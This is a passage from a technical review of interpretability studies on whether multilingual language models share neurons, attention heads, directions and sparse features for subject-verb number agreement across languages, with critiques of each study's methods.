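| mBERT and XLM-R (de Varda and Marelli) | Test method, sentences, number of layers and neurons | Amount of training text, tokenizer, an extra training task in mBERT |
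| mBERT in both studies | The model | Task, ranking method, length of lists, sentences |

Mueller and colleagues point out that autoregressive models read from left to right, much as people do. This alone doesn't explain why languages would share more neurons in these models. A possible reason is that an autoregressive model has to be able to predict a verb as soon as it has read the subject, whatever the language. An encoder can also use the words after the verb's position, which may give different clues in different languages. In "The doctor near the cars observes it", for example, mBERT can use "it" when filling in the verb.

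Some indirect evidence supports the idea that reading order matters. XLNet, which was trained on many word orders, shared fewer neurons between English constructions than GPT-2 did. But that result covers only English, and XLNet differs from GPT-2 in other ways.

Any difference between the encoder and autoregressive models in Mueller and colleagues' study could be due to size. Both autoregressive models have twice as many layers as the encoders and about two and a half times as many neurons. XGLM has about five times as many parameters as mBERT, which has 110 million. Size could plausibly explain the later peaks, since larger versions of GPT-2 also spread agreement more widely.

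Model size is a less natural explanation for the overlap. A common argument is that small models have few neurons to spare and so must reuse them across languages, which predicts more sharing in mBERT, not less. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, expected smaller models to share more for this reason. They tested whether an intervention learned in one language also works in others, and found no significant overall effect of size. However, they had only four models, all autoregressive and with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, so they could easily have missed an effect, and their result may not apply to a model as small as mBERT.

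The best evidence that training text matters comes from comparing mBERT with XLM-R, which have the same number of layers and neurons and both learn by filling in masked words. De Varda and Marelli call them "minimally different" and attribute the greater overlap in XLM-R to its larger training corpus. However, mBERT also learned to judge whether one sentence follows another, which XLM-R did not.

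This suggests that the amount of training text affects how many neurons encoders share across languages, and mBERT may share few partly because it was trained on less text. But XLM-R also has a different tokenizer, and it had less overlap than mBERT in one of the four comparisons.

Mueller and colleagues needed nouns and verbs that were single tokens. Because mBERT and XGLM have different tokenizers, the words and the number of sentences can differ between them. This could matter a good deal for mBERT, because changing the words changed its top neurons more than XGLM's. Mueller and colleagues don't report a comparison limited to words that both tokenizers keep whole.

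The two mBERT results come from the same model, so its training objective can't explain why they differ. The studies did use different tasks. Mueller and colleagues looked for neurons that affect which verb the model predicts in a masked position, while De Varda and Marelli looked for neurons that respond differently to correct and incorrect verbs already in the sentence.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues used an error-detection test on autoregressive models and found partial overlap between languages. Both types of model therefore show overlap on this kind of test. On tests of verb choice, XGLM shows overlap but mBERT shows very little.

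Perhaps mBERT detects agreement errors with neurons that several languages share but chooses verbs with neurons that are mostly specific to one language. De Varda and Marelli didn't intervene on the model, so it is also possible that mBERT makes little use of the shared neurons they found.

**Length of the lists.** A simpler interpretation is that a list of 30 neurons from the whole of mBERT is too short to reveal moderate sharing. In one test, English and French shared three times as many neurons as chance would produce when de Varda and Marelli compared the top 100 in one layer. Suppose Mueller and colleagues' lists had the same threefold enrichment. How often they would detect it depends on how the top neurons are distributed over the layers:

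| Where each list's 30 neurons are | Expected by chance | Expected with threefold enrichment | Chance of sharing at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the network | 0.09 | 0.27 | 3% |
| 15 in each of the same two layers | 0.59 | 1.76 | about 50% |
| All in the same layer | 1.17 | 3.5 | about 85% |

If the whole network is the pool, a significant result in mBERT requires at least two shared neurons. Unless the top neurons cluster in a few layers, the test would usually miss an overlap of the size de Varda and Marelli found. This could reconcile the two results for mBERT, but it doesn't explain why XGLM did better, because its lists were equally short and came from a larger network.

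### Newer encoders

mBERT is an old model, so it would help to know whether better encoders give the same result. There appears to be no published causal test of agreement across languages in XLM-R or in newer multilingual encoders such as EuroBERT and mmBERT. The claim that encoders rarely share agreement neurons between languages therefore rests on mBERT alone.

Newer encoders perform better on standard tasks. *mmBERT* (2025) reports an average score of 54.1 on a multilingual benchmark for text embeddings, compared with 52.4 for XLM-R. We can't tell from such scores which neurons the models use.

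Recent causal work on agreement across languages has focused on autoregressive models. Gidi and colleagues tested five model families and Boguraev and colleagues tested four models, but neither group tested encoders. Research on syntax in general rarely compares the two types. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies published up to July 2025. Only 13% covered both encoders and autoregressive models, and only 19% used interventions.

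The same review reports that encoders tended to do better than autoregressive models on BLiMP, a set of paired English sentences, one grammatical and one not. This is a reason not to generalise from mBERT's weak total effect, since training on masked words evidently doesn't prevent a model from learning syntax well.

The tokenizer problem that kept XLM-R out of the 2022 study also looks solvable. An experimenter could adapt Gidi and colleagues' approach to encoders by leaving the start of the verb visible and masking only its last token.

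### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to train an encoder and an autoregressive model on the same multilingual text, with the same tokenizer and the same numbers of layers and neurons. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) trained such pairs, but on what appears to be mainly English text and code. These Ettin models have between 17 million and 1 billion parameters, and the two models in each pair differ only in their objective and in whether they can attend to later words.

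A multilingual version would need a few additions:

- **A third model** that fills in masked words but can attend only to earlier ones. This would separate the effect of the objective from that of reading direction.
- **Several training runs of each model**, because the parts that handle agreement can change from one run to another.
- **Different amounts of training.** The Ettin encoders predicted 30% of the tokens for most of their training, while the autoregressive models predicted every token. The same text therefore gives an encoder fewer predictions to learn from.
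- **The same sentences for every model**, with and without words after the verb, and both kinds of test: choosing a missing verb and detecting a wrong one.
- **Lists of several lengths**, compared within layers and against a second sample from the same language.

If the objective or reading direction is responsible, the encoder should share fewer neurons than its autoregressive partner at every model size and amount of training. If the training text is responsible, the two should share about equally, and both should share more with more training text. If the task is responsible, the results for missing and wrong verbs should differ within each model. If the short lists are responsible, the encoder's overlap should rise clearly above chance as the lists get longer.

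Repeating the batch-by-batch patching on the existing Ettin pairs could answer part of the question. It would show whether encoders use a smaller share of their neurons for agreement in English, or whether Mueller and colleagues' encoders peaked earlier because those models were smaller.

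## Can a number signal found in one language change the verb in another?

Most of the experiments so far compared lists of important units, which can't show whether a number signal from one language works in another. Experimenters can test this directly by finding the direction in a model's activations that represents "plural" in English and adding it while the model reads a Spanish sentence with a singular subject.

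Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, tested this with Gemma 2B, an autoregressive model from Google with about two billion parameters. They chose Gemma because its vocabulary of 256,000 tokens keeps many non-English words whole.

### One head and one neuron in Gemma 2B

The researchers began with English prompts like "The executive that embarrassed the manager", which the model had to continue with "has" or "have". They used activation patching to find where the model held the subject's number at each layer. In the lower layers, patching the vector at the subject's position was enough to change the verb. In layer 13, attention moved the number information to the last position in the prompt, mostly through head 7, and the MLPs at that position then used it.

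Head 7 spreads its attention over much of the prompt rather than concentrating on the subject. This probably works because the words after the subject already carry its number. Patching showed the word "that" and the verb after it picking up this information in the middle layers.

Of the MLPs, the one in layer 13 contributed most to the choice of verb, and most of its contribution came from a single neuron, number 2069. Gemma's MLPs are gated, which means that each neuron's value is a product of two factors:

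neuron value = g(x · w_gate) × (x · w_in)

Here x is the residual stream vector, w_gate and w_in are two lists of learned weights, and g is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into roughly zero. The first factor determines whether the neuron is active, and the second can be positive or negative. An ordinary MLP neuron's activation can't go far below zero, so the neuron can push strongly in only one direction.

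An invented example with vectors of three numbers shows how one gated neuron can handle both singular and plural. Suppose w_in is (1, 2, −1) and the first factor is always 2. Suppose also that each unit of the neuron's value adds 0.3 to the logit of "are" and subtracts 0.3 from the logit of "is":

| Subject | Head's output | Dot product with w_in | Neuron value | Change in "are" | Change in "is" |
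|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | (−0.5, −1, 0.5) | −3 | −6 | −1.8 | +1.8 |
| Plural | (0.5, 1, −0.5) | 3 | 6 | +1.8 | −1.8 |

Adding (1, 2, −1) to the singular output turns it into the plural output, so the neuron's value goes from −6 to 6 and the model favours "are".

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found this pattern in the real model. The dot product between the output of head 7 and the input weights of neuron 2069 was negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones. Positive values of the neuron promote "are" and "were". Negative values promote "is", "has" and "was", but also a few plural verbs from other languages, such as Italian *sembrano* ("they seem").

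To find the direction head 7 writes in, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction for the head's outputs cleanly separated singular from plural subjects, so the head seems to write number along a single direction, as in Pythia-1b.

### The English direction in Spanish sentences

The Spanish prompts followed the same pattern as the English ones, with nouns and verbs that GPT-4 had suggested and that Gemma's tokenizer keeps as single tokens. Patching again identified head 7 in layer 13 as important. One head in layer 17 favored the correct verb and another worked against it, and both were the same heads as in English. So far, this is evidence about where the model processes agreement, as is the partial overlap between heads that Gidi and colleagues later found across 29 languages.

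For the interchange test, Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the direction they had computed from English prompts and changed the head's output while Gemma processed Spanish ones:

new output = old output ± α × English direction

They chose the size of the change, α, on a separate set of examples. Adding the direction made the model prefer plural verbs after singular Spanish subjects, on average, and subtracting it made the model prefer singular verbs after plural subjects. In one example, the ten most likely next words originally included *era*, *es* and *fue* ("was", "is" and "was"). After the change they included *son* and *eran* ("are" and "were"), while common words such as *de*, *en* and *y* stayed on the list. The English direction changed the verb's number without making the model switch to English or disrupting its other predictions much.

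This is much stronger evidence of sharing than an overlap between two lists. If the model used the same direction for Spanish but with the opposite sign, adding the English plural signal would have pushed the verb towards the singular. But because the researchers tuned α, we don't know whether the signal from an ordinary English sentence would be large enough to flip a Spanish verb. Copying the head's output from an English plural prompt into a Spanish singular one would test that. The researchers also don't report the effect of adding a random vector of the same size, although it would be unlikely to flip the verb both ways and leave the other predictions unchanged.

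The result was weaker in Gemma 2 2B, a model of similar size from the next generation. Head 3 in layer 19 plays the same role there and also writes the subject's number along one direction. Subtracting the English direction after plural Spanish subjects completely flipped the model's preference to the singular verb. Adding it after singular subjects weakened the preference for the singular verb but didn't reverse it.

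English and Spanish also differ in the later layers of Gemma 2B, where the layer 17 MLP contributed much more in Spanish, partly through neurons that seem to be used only for languages other than English. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found one of these, neuron 1138, through the Spanish prompts. It is inactive when the subject is singular, but when the subject is plural it promotes plural verbs in Italian (*avevano*), Portuguese (*terão*) and French (*ont*) as well as Spanish (*poseen*).

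We would expect some difference at this stage, since the model has to produce different words in each language. More surprisingly, neuron 2069 contributes to the final choice in both languages. It can raise the scores of English and Spanish plural verbs together, presumably because other parts of the model have already made English words unlikely in a Spanish sentence.

The experiment covers only the present and past tenses of "be" and "have", the most common verbs in both languages and among the most irregular. A model might treat these verbs differently from a regular verb like "observe". English and Spanish are also related and share an alphabet and many words. Ferrando and Costa-jussà caution that the result may not hold for more distant languages or for models other than Gemma.

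### Swapping one coordinate in twelve languages

Boguraev and colleagues tested many more pairs of languages, using mGPT, Tiny Aya and two sizes of Llama 3.2. Their prompts had the form "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", followed by "is" or "are". They used distributed alignment search, a method that learns a direction by gradient descent instead of taking it from a principal component analysis. If *b* is a vector from the singular prompt, *s* the vector from the same place in the plural prompt and *a* a direction of length 1, the intervention is

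new vector = *b* + (*s* · *a* − *b* · *a*) *a*

This replaces the component of *b* along *a* with that of *s* and leaves everything else unchanged. Training adjusted *a* until the swap made the model choose "are" after a singular English subject. The researchers then kept *a* fixed and made the same swap between, say, a singular and a plural French prompt. Success in French is more informative than success in English, because training selected *a* for its effect in English and used no French sentences.

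They learned separate directions for every layer and for three positions in the prompt: the subject, the preposition and the second noun. The twelve languages were English, German, Dutch, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Galician, Romanian, Russian, Bulgarian and Farsi. In all four models and at all three positions, directions from one language affected verbs in the other languages more than they affected the results of two control tests. One control replaced the verbs with unrelated words such as "dog" and "give", which the subject's number shouldn't affect. The other applied the number directions to different constructions, such as the choice between "he" and "she".

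The prompts in different languages were close translations of each other, so a learned direction might capture the meanings of particular words and not number in general. To check this, Boguraev and colleagues tested directions learned with "is" and "are" on "has" and "have", and did the same with other verb pairs in the other languages. The directions still worked across languages, so they probably don't depend on particular verbs. They could still depend on particular nouns, because the subject nouns stayed the same.

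The swap also doesn't test whether plural has the same sign in both languages. Suppose that, along the direction learned from English, French singular subjects have the value −3 and plural ones +3. The swap replaces −3 with +3, and the verb turns plural. If French used the opposite signs, the swap would replace +3 with −3, still the French plural value, and the verb would still turn plural. The experiment therefore shows that these languages encode number along similar axes. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's experiment does test the sign for English and Spanish, because they added a fixed English vector that would have had the wrong effect if the signs had differed.

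All twelve languages are Indo-European, so this result says nothing about, for example, Finnish or Arabic.

### Does a fixed direction work beyond Indo-European?

Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, added fixed directions in a more varied set of 17 languages, including Finnish, Estonian, Turkish, Basque and Arabic. The model was a version of XGLM with 1.7 billion parameters, three times as many as the one Mueller and colleagues tested. For each language, Rahbar trained a linear classifier on activations at the verb to distinguish sentences with correct agreement from sentences with an error. Rahbar then used the classifier's weights as the direction and added it in the model's middle layer while the model processed sentences in another language.

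The outcome was the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one. On average, a language's own direction increased this difference by 6.21 more than random directions of the same size did, and a direction from another language increased it by 2.85 more. Relative to random directions, these gains multiply the ratio of the correct sentence's probability to the incorrect one's by about 500 and 17, respectively. Directions from another language increased the difference more than random ones did in 223 of 272 ordered language pairs.

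However, these directions represent the contrast between correct and incorrect agreement, not singular and plural. Adding one can strengthen the model's preference for whichever verb form is right, but it probably wouldn't turn a singular verb plural. The study is evidence that some signal related to correct agreement works across languages, but it doesn't show that a number signal does.

There is also reason to doubt that the benefit comes from agreement. In Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, the classifier did no better than guessing on new sentences in its own language. Yet directions from all 17 languages, including these four, helped more than random directions when averaged over the other languages. If a direction can't separate correct from incorrect sentences in Hindi, any benefit it has in French probably doesn't come from a shared representation of agreement. Rahbar notes that the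 random directions matched the real ones only in size, and suggests classifiers trained on shuffled labels as a stricter comparison.

### Features that many languages share

The experiments above looked for one direction at a time. A sparse autoencoder searches for thousands of directions without being told what they should represent. It is a small network that rewrites a model's activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

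x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + … + error

The vector b is a constant, each v is a direction called a sparse feature, and each f is a number measuring how active that feature is. Training makes the error small while penalising activity, so nearly all the f's are zero for any one token. At the French word *médecins* ("doctors"), for instance, an autoencoder's feature for plural nouns might have activity 3.1, its feature for medicine 1.4, and its feature for French 0.8, with almost no others active.

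A sparse autoencoder can turn a pattern spread over several hundred neurons into a single feature. If a model uses the same pattern for two languages, that feature would appear on both languages' lists, even if their top-ranked neurons differ.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained autoencoders on the middle layer of two eight-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Over 90% of Llama-3-8B's training text was English, while Aya-23-8B was designed for 23 languages. The study covers those 23 languages and grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense.

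For each concept and language, the researchers trained a linear classifier to detect the concept in a sentence. They estimated each feature's effect on the classifier's output with a refined form of attribution patching, which uses the slope at ten points between the two activations instead of one. They then compared the 32 most influential features across languages.

The overlap reached 50% for some concepts and tended to be higher for concepts that more languages have, such as number. The measure is intersection over union, so for two languages 50% means that about 21 of the 32 features are the same. Llama's autoencoder has 32,768 features, and two random lists of 32 would share 0.03 features on average. The real chance level is higher, because rarely active features are unlikely to make the list, but it is probably still far below 21. The results for Llama and Aya were similar, which suggests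 that shared features can develop without balanced training text.

The autoencoders may have increased the overlap, because Brinkmann and colleagues trained them on mostly English text. If Llama has a special direction for Turkish plurals, an autoencoder trained on little Turkish may not learn it. The most influential features for Turkish would then come from a set learned largely from English. The researchers tested the autoencoders by replacing Llama's activations with their reconstructions and measuring how well Llama still predicted text. The reconstructions preserved 93% of the benefit of the original activations in English and French, but 85% in Turkish and 81% in Chinese. They therefore lose more information in the languages where we would most like to look for separate features.

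### Number in a sentence is not the same as agreement

Brinkmann and colleagues next removed features and measured how well the classifiers worked without them. They called a feature multilingual if it was on the top-32 lists of at least two languages. Removing all multilingual features in Llama reduced average accuracy to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of them reduced it to 64%. A fairly small set of widely shared features therefore carries most of the information the classifiers use. These averages cover all grammatical concepts, not just number.

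Like Stańczak and colleagues' probe, however, the classifiers don't test agreement. Each takes as its input the sum of the activations at all the tokens in a sentence. In "The doctor near the cars observes it", a feature that responds to "cars" helps detect a plural, even though the subject and verb are both singular. "The doctors observes it" also contains a plural, but its verb doesn't agree with its subject.

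The loss of accuracy also doesn't show that Llama itself needs the features. The autoencoder and the classifiers work on the same layer, so Brinkmann and colleagues could lower the classifiers' accuracy without involving any later part of the model. De Varda and Marelli's test of neuron 5066 had the same limitation.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested the model's behaviour in a separate experiment on translation between English, French, German and Turkish. For each concept, they inspected the multilingual features by hand and chose one whose activation pattern was easy to interpret. While the model translated, they fixed that feature's activation at a multiple of its highest value on ordinary text. They tested 64 sentences per setting in each translation direction.

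They scored the results by running the translations made with and without the intervention through the model again and checking whether the classifier gave them different labels. Intervening on one feature was often enough to change the concept, but for some concepts it often failed. They report that activating the same plural feature can produce plural verbs in different languages. The interventions rarely changed the classifiers' labels for other concepts. For example, changing the number usually didn't change the labels for tense and gender.

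This shows that the features influence what Llama writes, which the removal test could not show. But it doesn't isolate agreement, because the intervention was active at every step of the translation, so the plural feature could affect the noun as well as the verb. Llama could translate "The parent was" as *Les parents étaient* ("The parents were"), which makes both subject and verb plural, or as *Le parent étaient*, which makes only the verb plural and breaks agreement. A classifier that adds up the activations at every word might label both as plural. In the experiments with fixed prompts, the subject was already in place and only the verb could change.

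Steering also had practical problems. Brinkmann and colleagues had to adjust the strength for each concept and language, and set it well beyond the feature's normal range. On more natural sentences, the intervention sometimes did nothing or produced nonsense. They also noticed that some features with a large effect on the classifier had much less effect on the model's output.

### Features that affect the verb

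In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) measured, without the classifier, how sparse features affect the choice of verb in English. They studied Pythia-70M, a very small model, and then Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In all three, nearly all the number features they found in the input vectors for subject nouns were active for plurals and close to zero for singulars. The models seem to mark plural subjects, with singular as the default.

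Changing a feature therefore doesn't necessarily have equal effects in both directions. The table gives the effect of each larger model's most important plural feature, as a share of the change from switching the whole subject:

| Model | Sentence type | Removing the plural feature | Adding the plural feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | The men in the park | 47% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 2B | The men that the dog sees | 56% | 26% |
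| Llama-3.1-8B | The men in the park | 33% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | The men that the dog sees | 46% | 69% |

In Gemma 2 2B, making a plural subject singular is easier than the reverse. This matches Ferrando and Costa-jussà's result in the same model, where the English direction fully flipped Spanish verbs only after plural subjects. Perhaps removing the plural signal is enough to return the model to its singular default, while making a singular subject plural requires adding several cues at once. This explanation is tentative because the two studies intervened at opposite ends of the network and Llama shows the opposite asymmetry.

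Solinsky and Pakhomov also found a feature in Pythia-70M's output layer that promotes plural verbs. The 100 words it promotes most include French *sont* ("are"), Portuguese *são* ("are") and Italian *hanno* ("have"), along with many English verbs. Like neuron 2069 in Gemma, this feature suggests that languages can share part of the last step too. Solinsky and Pakhomov identified the words from the model's output weights and did not test the feature on French, Portuguese or Italian sentences.

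They also point out a problem with counting features. Several of the features behaved almost identically, and they suspect that the autoencoder had split one feature into several. If that happens, different copies of the same feature could rank highly in French and English, making the measured overlap too low. Boguraev and colleagues give two more reasons to avoid sparse autoencoders: other researchers have found that the features change from one training run to the next, and that autoencoders produce seemingly interpretable features even for models with random weights.

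### When do shared features appear during training?

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed features through the training of BLOOM-1B, an open multilingual model. To match features across versions that had read 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens, they used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one shared list of features for several versions of a model. For number agreement in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Arabic, they estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the model's preference for the correct verb. They then compared the ten features with the largest estimated effects in each language.

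In BLOOM, languages already shared some features after 6 billion tokens of training. The overlap fell slightly at 55 billion for the four European languages and was clearly higher at 341 billion, especially among those four. Accuracy hardly changed between the last two versions, so the languages came to share more features after the model had already learned the task. Pythia-1b's English circuit similarly kept changing after the model's accuracy had levelled off.

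Shared features differ in how relevant they seem to agreement, so a count of them should be interpreted with care. One that ranked highly for English and French responds to relative pronouns such as "that" and *que*, and to their Arabic equivalent. It could plausibly help the model work out which noun is the subject. The researchers could find this kind of feature because they estimated the effect of removing features. The swap-number intervention would probably miss it. But another shared feature responds to words for "boss" in five languages, probably because that noun is common in the test sentences. And most of the overlap between Hindi and the other languages came from features for punctuation and brackets.

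Bayazit and colleagues suggest that BLOOM keeps more language-specific features for Hindi and Arabic because their agreement rules are more complex. In Hindi, for example, the verb can agree with the object, and the top Hindi features carry more information about objects and verbal aspect than the English and French ones. The study covered only the middle layer and measured how much each language relies on a feature. It did not test whether activating a feature has the same effect on the verb in different languages.

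## Which languages share the most?

In BLOOM, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese came to share more agreement features with one another than with Hindi or Arabic, but six languages are too few to tell why. Two studies from 2026 cover many more. Gidi and colleagues compared attention heads across 29 languages and found the most sharing between languages whose verbs visibly change with the subject. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared neurons across 90 languages and found more overlap between languages with similar syntax.

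### A grammar drill in 29 languages

Gidi and colleagues wrote one prompt and translated it into each language. In English it reads "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: they", and the model should continue with "speak", or with "speaks" if the pronoun is "he". They tested six autoregressive models from five families (BLOOM, Gemma 2, Llama, Mistral and Qwen2), with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

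Most of the verbs came from UniMorph, a database of inflected word forms. The researchers kept a prompt only if the model completed it correctly. Of the 34 initial languages, 29 had at least 50 usable prompts in one or more models. The tested verb forms change with the subject in 24 of these languages, but not in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish. English is in between because only the third person singular has its own ending.

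Each test changes nothing but the pronoun. There are four contrasts: "I" and "you", "I" and "he", "we" and "they", and "he" and "they". Only the last changes number alone. The researchers patch each head's output from the prompt with "they" into the prompt with "he" and score the result in two ways:

target-logit recovery = logit of the "they" form after patching − its logit before patching

minimal-pair recovery = (D after patching − D with "he") / (D with "they" − D with "he")

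Here D is the logit of the "they" form minus the logit of the "he" form. The researchers average D over 50 prompts before dividing, so a few prompts with extreme ratios can't dominate the result, as they could in the older indirect-effect scores.

The two scores can disagree. Suppose a tokenizer splits Spanish *meten* ("they put") into *met* and *en*, and *mete* ("he puts") into *met* and *e*. The model sees the pronoun and *met*, and has to choose the ending. With invented logits:

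| Run | Logit of *en* | Logit of *e* | D | Target-logit recovery | Minimal-pair recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They" | 12 | 8 | 4 | | |
| "He" | 7 | 11 | −4 | | |
| "He", head A patched | 9 | 10 | −1 | 2 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| "He", head B patched | 9 | 13 | −4 | 2 | 0 |

Both heads raise the logit of the plural ending by 2, but only head A moves the model towards the plural. Head B makes both endings more likely, which has nothing to do with agreement. Minimal-pair recovery is therefore the better measure of agreement, but it requires two different verb forms. Swedish uses *talar* with every subject, so any comparison that includes Swedish must use target-logit recovery.

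Scoring every head gives a map of the model for each language. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the map is a list of 1,024 scores. Gidi and colleagues take the absolute values of the scores and calculate the Pearson correlation between two languages' maps, using the same model and the same change of pronoun for both. A high correlation means the same heads matter in both languages.

### Languages with visible agreement

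Among the 24 languages that mark agreement on the verb, the average correlation is 0.59 by minimal-pair recovery. It varies with the contrast:

| Contrast | Average correlation in each direction |
|---|---|
| "I" and "you" | 0.69 and 0.63 |
| "I" and "he" | 0.60 and 0.64 |
| "he" and "they" | 0.54 and 0.56 |
| "we" and "they" | 0.52 and 0.50 |

The singular–plural contrast, which most of the earlier experiments used, is below the average. A correlation of 0.55 means one language's map accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other's. This is substantial sharing, but the remaining 70% or so could reflect noise and heads that matter in only one of the languages.

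The standard deviation of 0.32 is large. One standard deviation below the average is 0.27 and one above is 0.91, so some pairs of maps are nearly identical while others have little in common. This spread combines differences between languages, models and contrasts. The average covers 11,622 comparisons, but each map appears in many of them, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would be. With 24 languages, six models, four contrasts and two directions, there can be at most 1,152 separate maps.

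The marking languages resemble one another less, and the results vary more, when we measure target-logit recovery. We would expect this if heads that support verb endings in general, like head B, differ more between languages than heads that select a particular ending.

In every model family, correlations between a language that marks agreement and Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish are clearly lower than those between two languages that mark it. Gidi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models share heads when languages require the same grammatical operation. The result also serves as a control for prompt layout. The Swedish and German prompts both have an infinitive, a colon and a pronoun, so if the layout produced the correlations, German should correlate as strongly with Swedish as it does with languages like Dutch that mark agreement.

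However, low correlations don't show that the model uses different heads for the same job in Swedish, because Swedish has no subject–verb agreement to compute. Changing "I" to "they" may barely affect the logit of *talar*, in which case the Swedish map contains mostly noise. Pearson correlation ignores the overall size of the effects, so a map of tiny, random effects counts as much as a map of large ones. The non-marking languages also correlate weakly with one another, which fits this explanation.

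### English in the third person singular

English allows a better comparison because it marks agreement in only two of the four contrasts. In all six models, the English maps were more similar to those of the marking languages in the two contrasts where English marks agreement than in the two where it doesn't. The difference was largest in Gemma-2-9B and BLOOM-7B1 and smallest in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

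Since this compares English with itself, differences in alphabet, language family or amount of training text can't explain the shift. Nor do the contrasts that English marks seem to produce more similar maps in general. Among the marking languages, "I" and "he" together with "he" and "they" average 0.59, and the two contrasts that English leaves unmarked also average 0.59. (These averages use minimal-pair recovery, whereas the English comparison uses target-logit recovery.)

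The maps for unmarked English contexts may be mostly noise, like the Swedish ones, so we can again learn little from the low correlations there. The correlations increase when English does have an ending to choose, because the heads that matter are then partly those that matter in languages with much richer agreement. This increase is evidence that these models did not learn *-s* as an isolated English pattern.

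### What do the shared heads attend to?

Gidi and colleagues also examined where the important heads get their information. For each language they took the 20 heads with the largest effects. They measured how much attention each head gave to the pronoun, to the infinitive and to the rest of the prompt at the point where the model predicts the last token of the verb:

| Languages and score | Pronoun | Infinitive | Everything else |
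|---|---|---|---|
| Marking, minimal-pair recovery | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Marking, target-logit recovery | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Non-marking, target-logit recovery | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.76 |

The heads that matter in marking languages attend more to the pronoun, which provides the information about person and number. But more than two thirds of their attention still goes to other parts of the prompt. Some of those words may also carry information about the subject, but the measurement can't distinguish them from words that don't.

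Tokenization may also affect these shares. If the tokenizer keeps a verb whole, the model predicts it at the pronoun's position, so an attention head attends to the pronoun from that same position. If the tokenizer splits the verb, the model predicts the ending one or more tokens later, and a head has to attend back to the pronoun. The tokenizer splits verbs more often in some languages than in others, so this could explain part of the gap between 0.29 and 0.18.

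The researchers took heads that were in the top 20 of two marking languages, compared each head's three attention shares between the languages, and found an average similarity of 0.93. They conclude that the shared heads do similar work in both languages. But three numbers that add up to 1 describe a head very coarsely, and such profiles can easily look alike. Gidi and colleagues describe the average profiles of marking and non-marking languages in the table as a "stark contrast", yet these profiles have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and a Pearson correlation of 0.97.

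Individual heads vary more than these averages, so two unrelated heads would usually be less similar than that. But a score of 0.93 still needs a baseline, because a head has the same weights in every language and the prompts have nearly the same layout. A head that mostly attends to the previous token will do so in both French and Finnish, whether or not it has anything to do with agreement. Comparing randomly chosen heads with themselves across languages would show how much of the similarity comes from the shared weights and layout. Without that baseline, the attention results are compatible with a shared function but add little evidence for it.

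### How far do the drill results extend?

The prompts look like entries in a grammar book. Models were probably trained on many web pages of verb tables, and might handle "Conjugation of the verb" with heads they use less in ordinary text. The subject is always a pronoun right next to the verb, so the model doesn't have to find it or ignore an attractor. A pronoun is also an easy subject. Jumelet and colleagues found that models judge person agreement more confidently than number agreement, and suggest this is because first and second person subjects are mostly a small, fixed set of pronouns. The heads that link "they" to a verb might not be the ones that link "the doctors" to it across a relative clause.

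Using only prompts that the model completes correctly makes sense for patching, because patching can't restore a correct preference that the model never had. But this filter may make sharing look more common than it is. If a model gets Latvian verbs right mainly when it can handle them the same way as verbs in other languages, the filter will keep those verbs and drop the ones the model handles differently.

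The study also leaves out the MLPs. Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched attention and MLP outputs separately in English and found most of the units that respond to agreement errors in the MLP outputs. Attention heads may still carry the subject's number to the verb, as they do in Pythia-1b and Gemma 2B. Two languages could share that step and then use quite different MLP neurons.

A head is also a large unit, so two languages could use the same head but different directions within its output, and their maps would still be highly correlated. This is one reason to expect more overlap between heads than between neurons.

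### Training, size and instruction tuning

Gidi and colleagues also examined a 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model at eight points in its training, from step 1,000 to step 300,000. Correlations between languages tended to rise over training on both scores, though the curves for minimal-pair recovery were noisier. The correlation rose early and then levelled off for some pairs of languages, and rose gradually for others.

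The rise is consistent with the growing overlap between sparse features that Bayazit and colleagues found in a smaller BLOOM model. But part of it may come from the maps becoming less noisy. When a model has barely learned agreement, patching effects are small and noise distorts the maps more. As the effects grow, the correlation between languages can rise even if the degree of sharing stays the same. Comparing two samples of the same language at each checkpoint would show how much of the rise comes from reduced noise.

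*Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) followed three sizes of BLOOM during training and found that the overlap across languages between neurons encoding linguistic features tended to increase, but dropped severely at various points, especially in the smaller models. A comparison between two finished models could therefore depend partly on when training stopped.

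This may be one reason why model size has no consistent effect in Gidi and colleagues' results. In some model families the larger models had higher correlations between languages, and in others size made little difference. Stańczak and colleagues concluded that larger encoders share fewer neurons, because the large XLM-R had less overlap than the smaller one across grammatical categories overall. For grammatical number, however, the large model had significant overlap in more language pairs. So agreement shows no clear trend with size in either type of model.

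Accuracy doesn't explain the correlations either. A model can conjugate verbs equally well in two languages that differ noticeably in how much they share with others. Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, changed the correlations only slightly and in no consistent direction across five pairs of models, so the sharing seems to develop while the model learns to predict text.

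### Neurons that respond to errors

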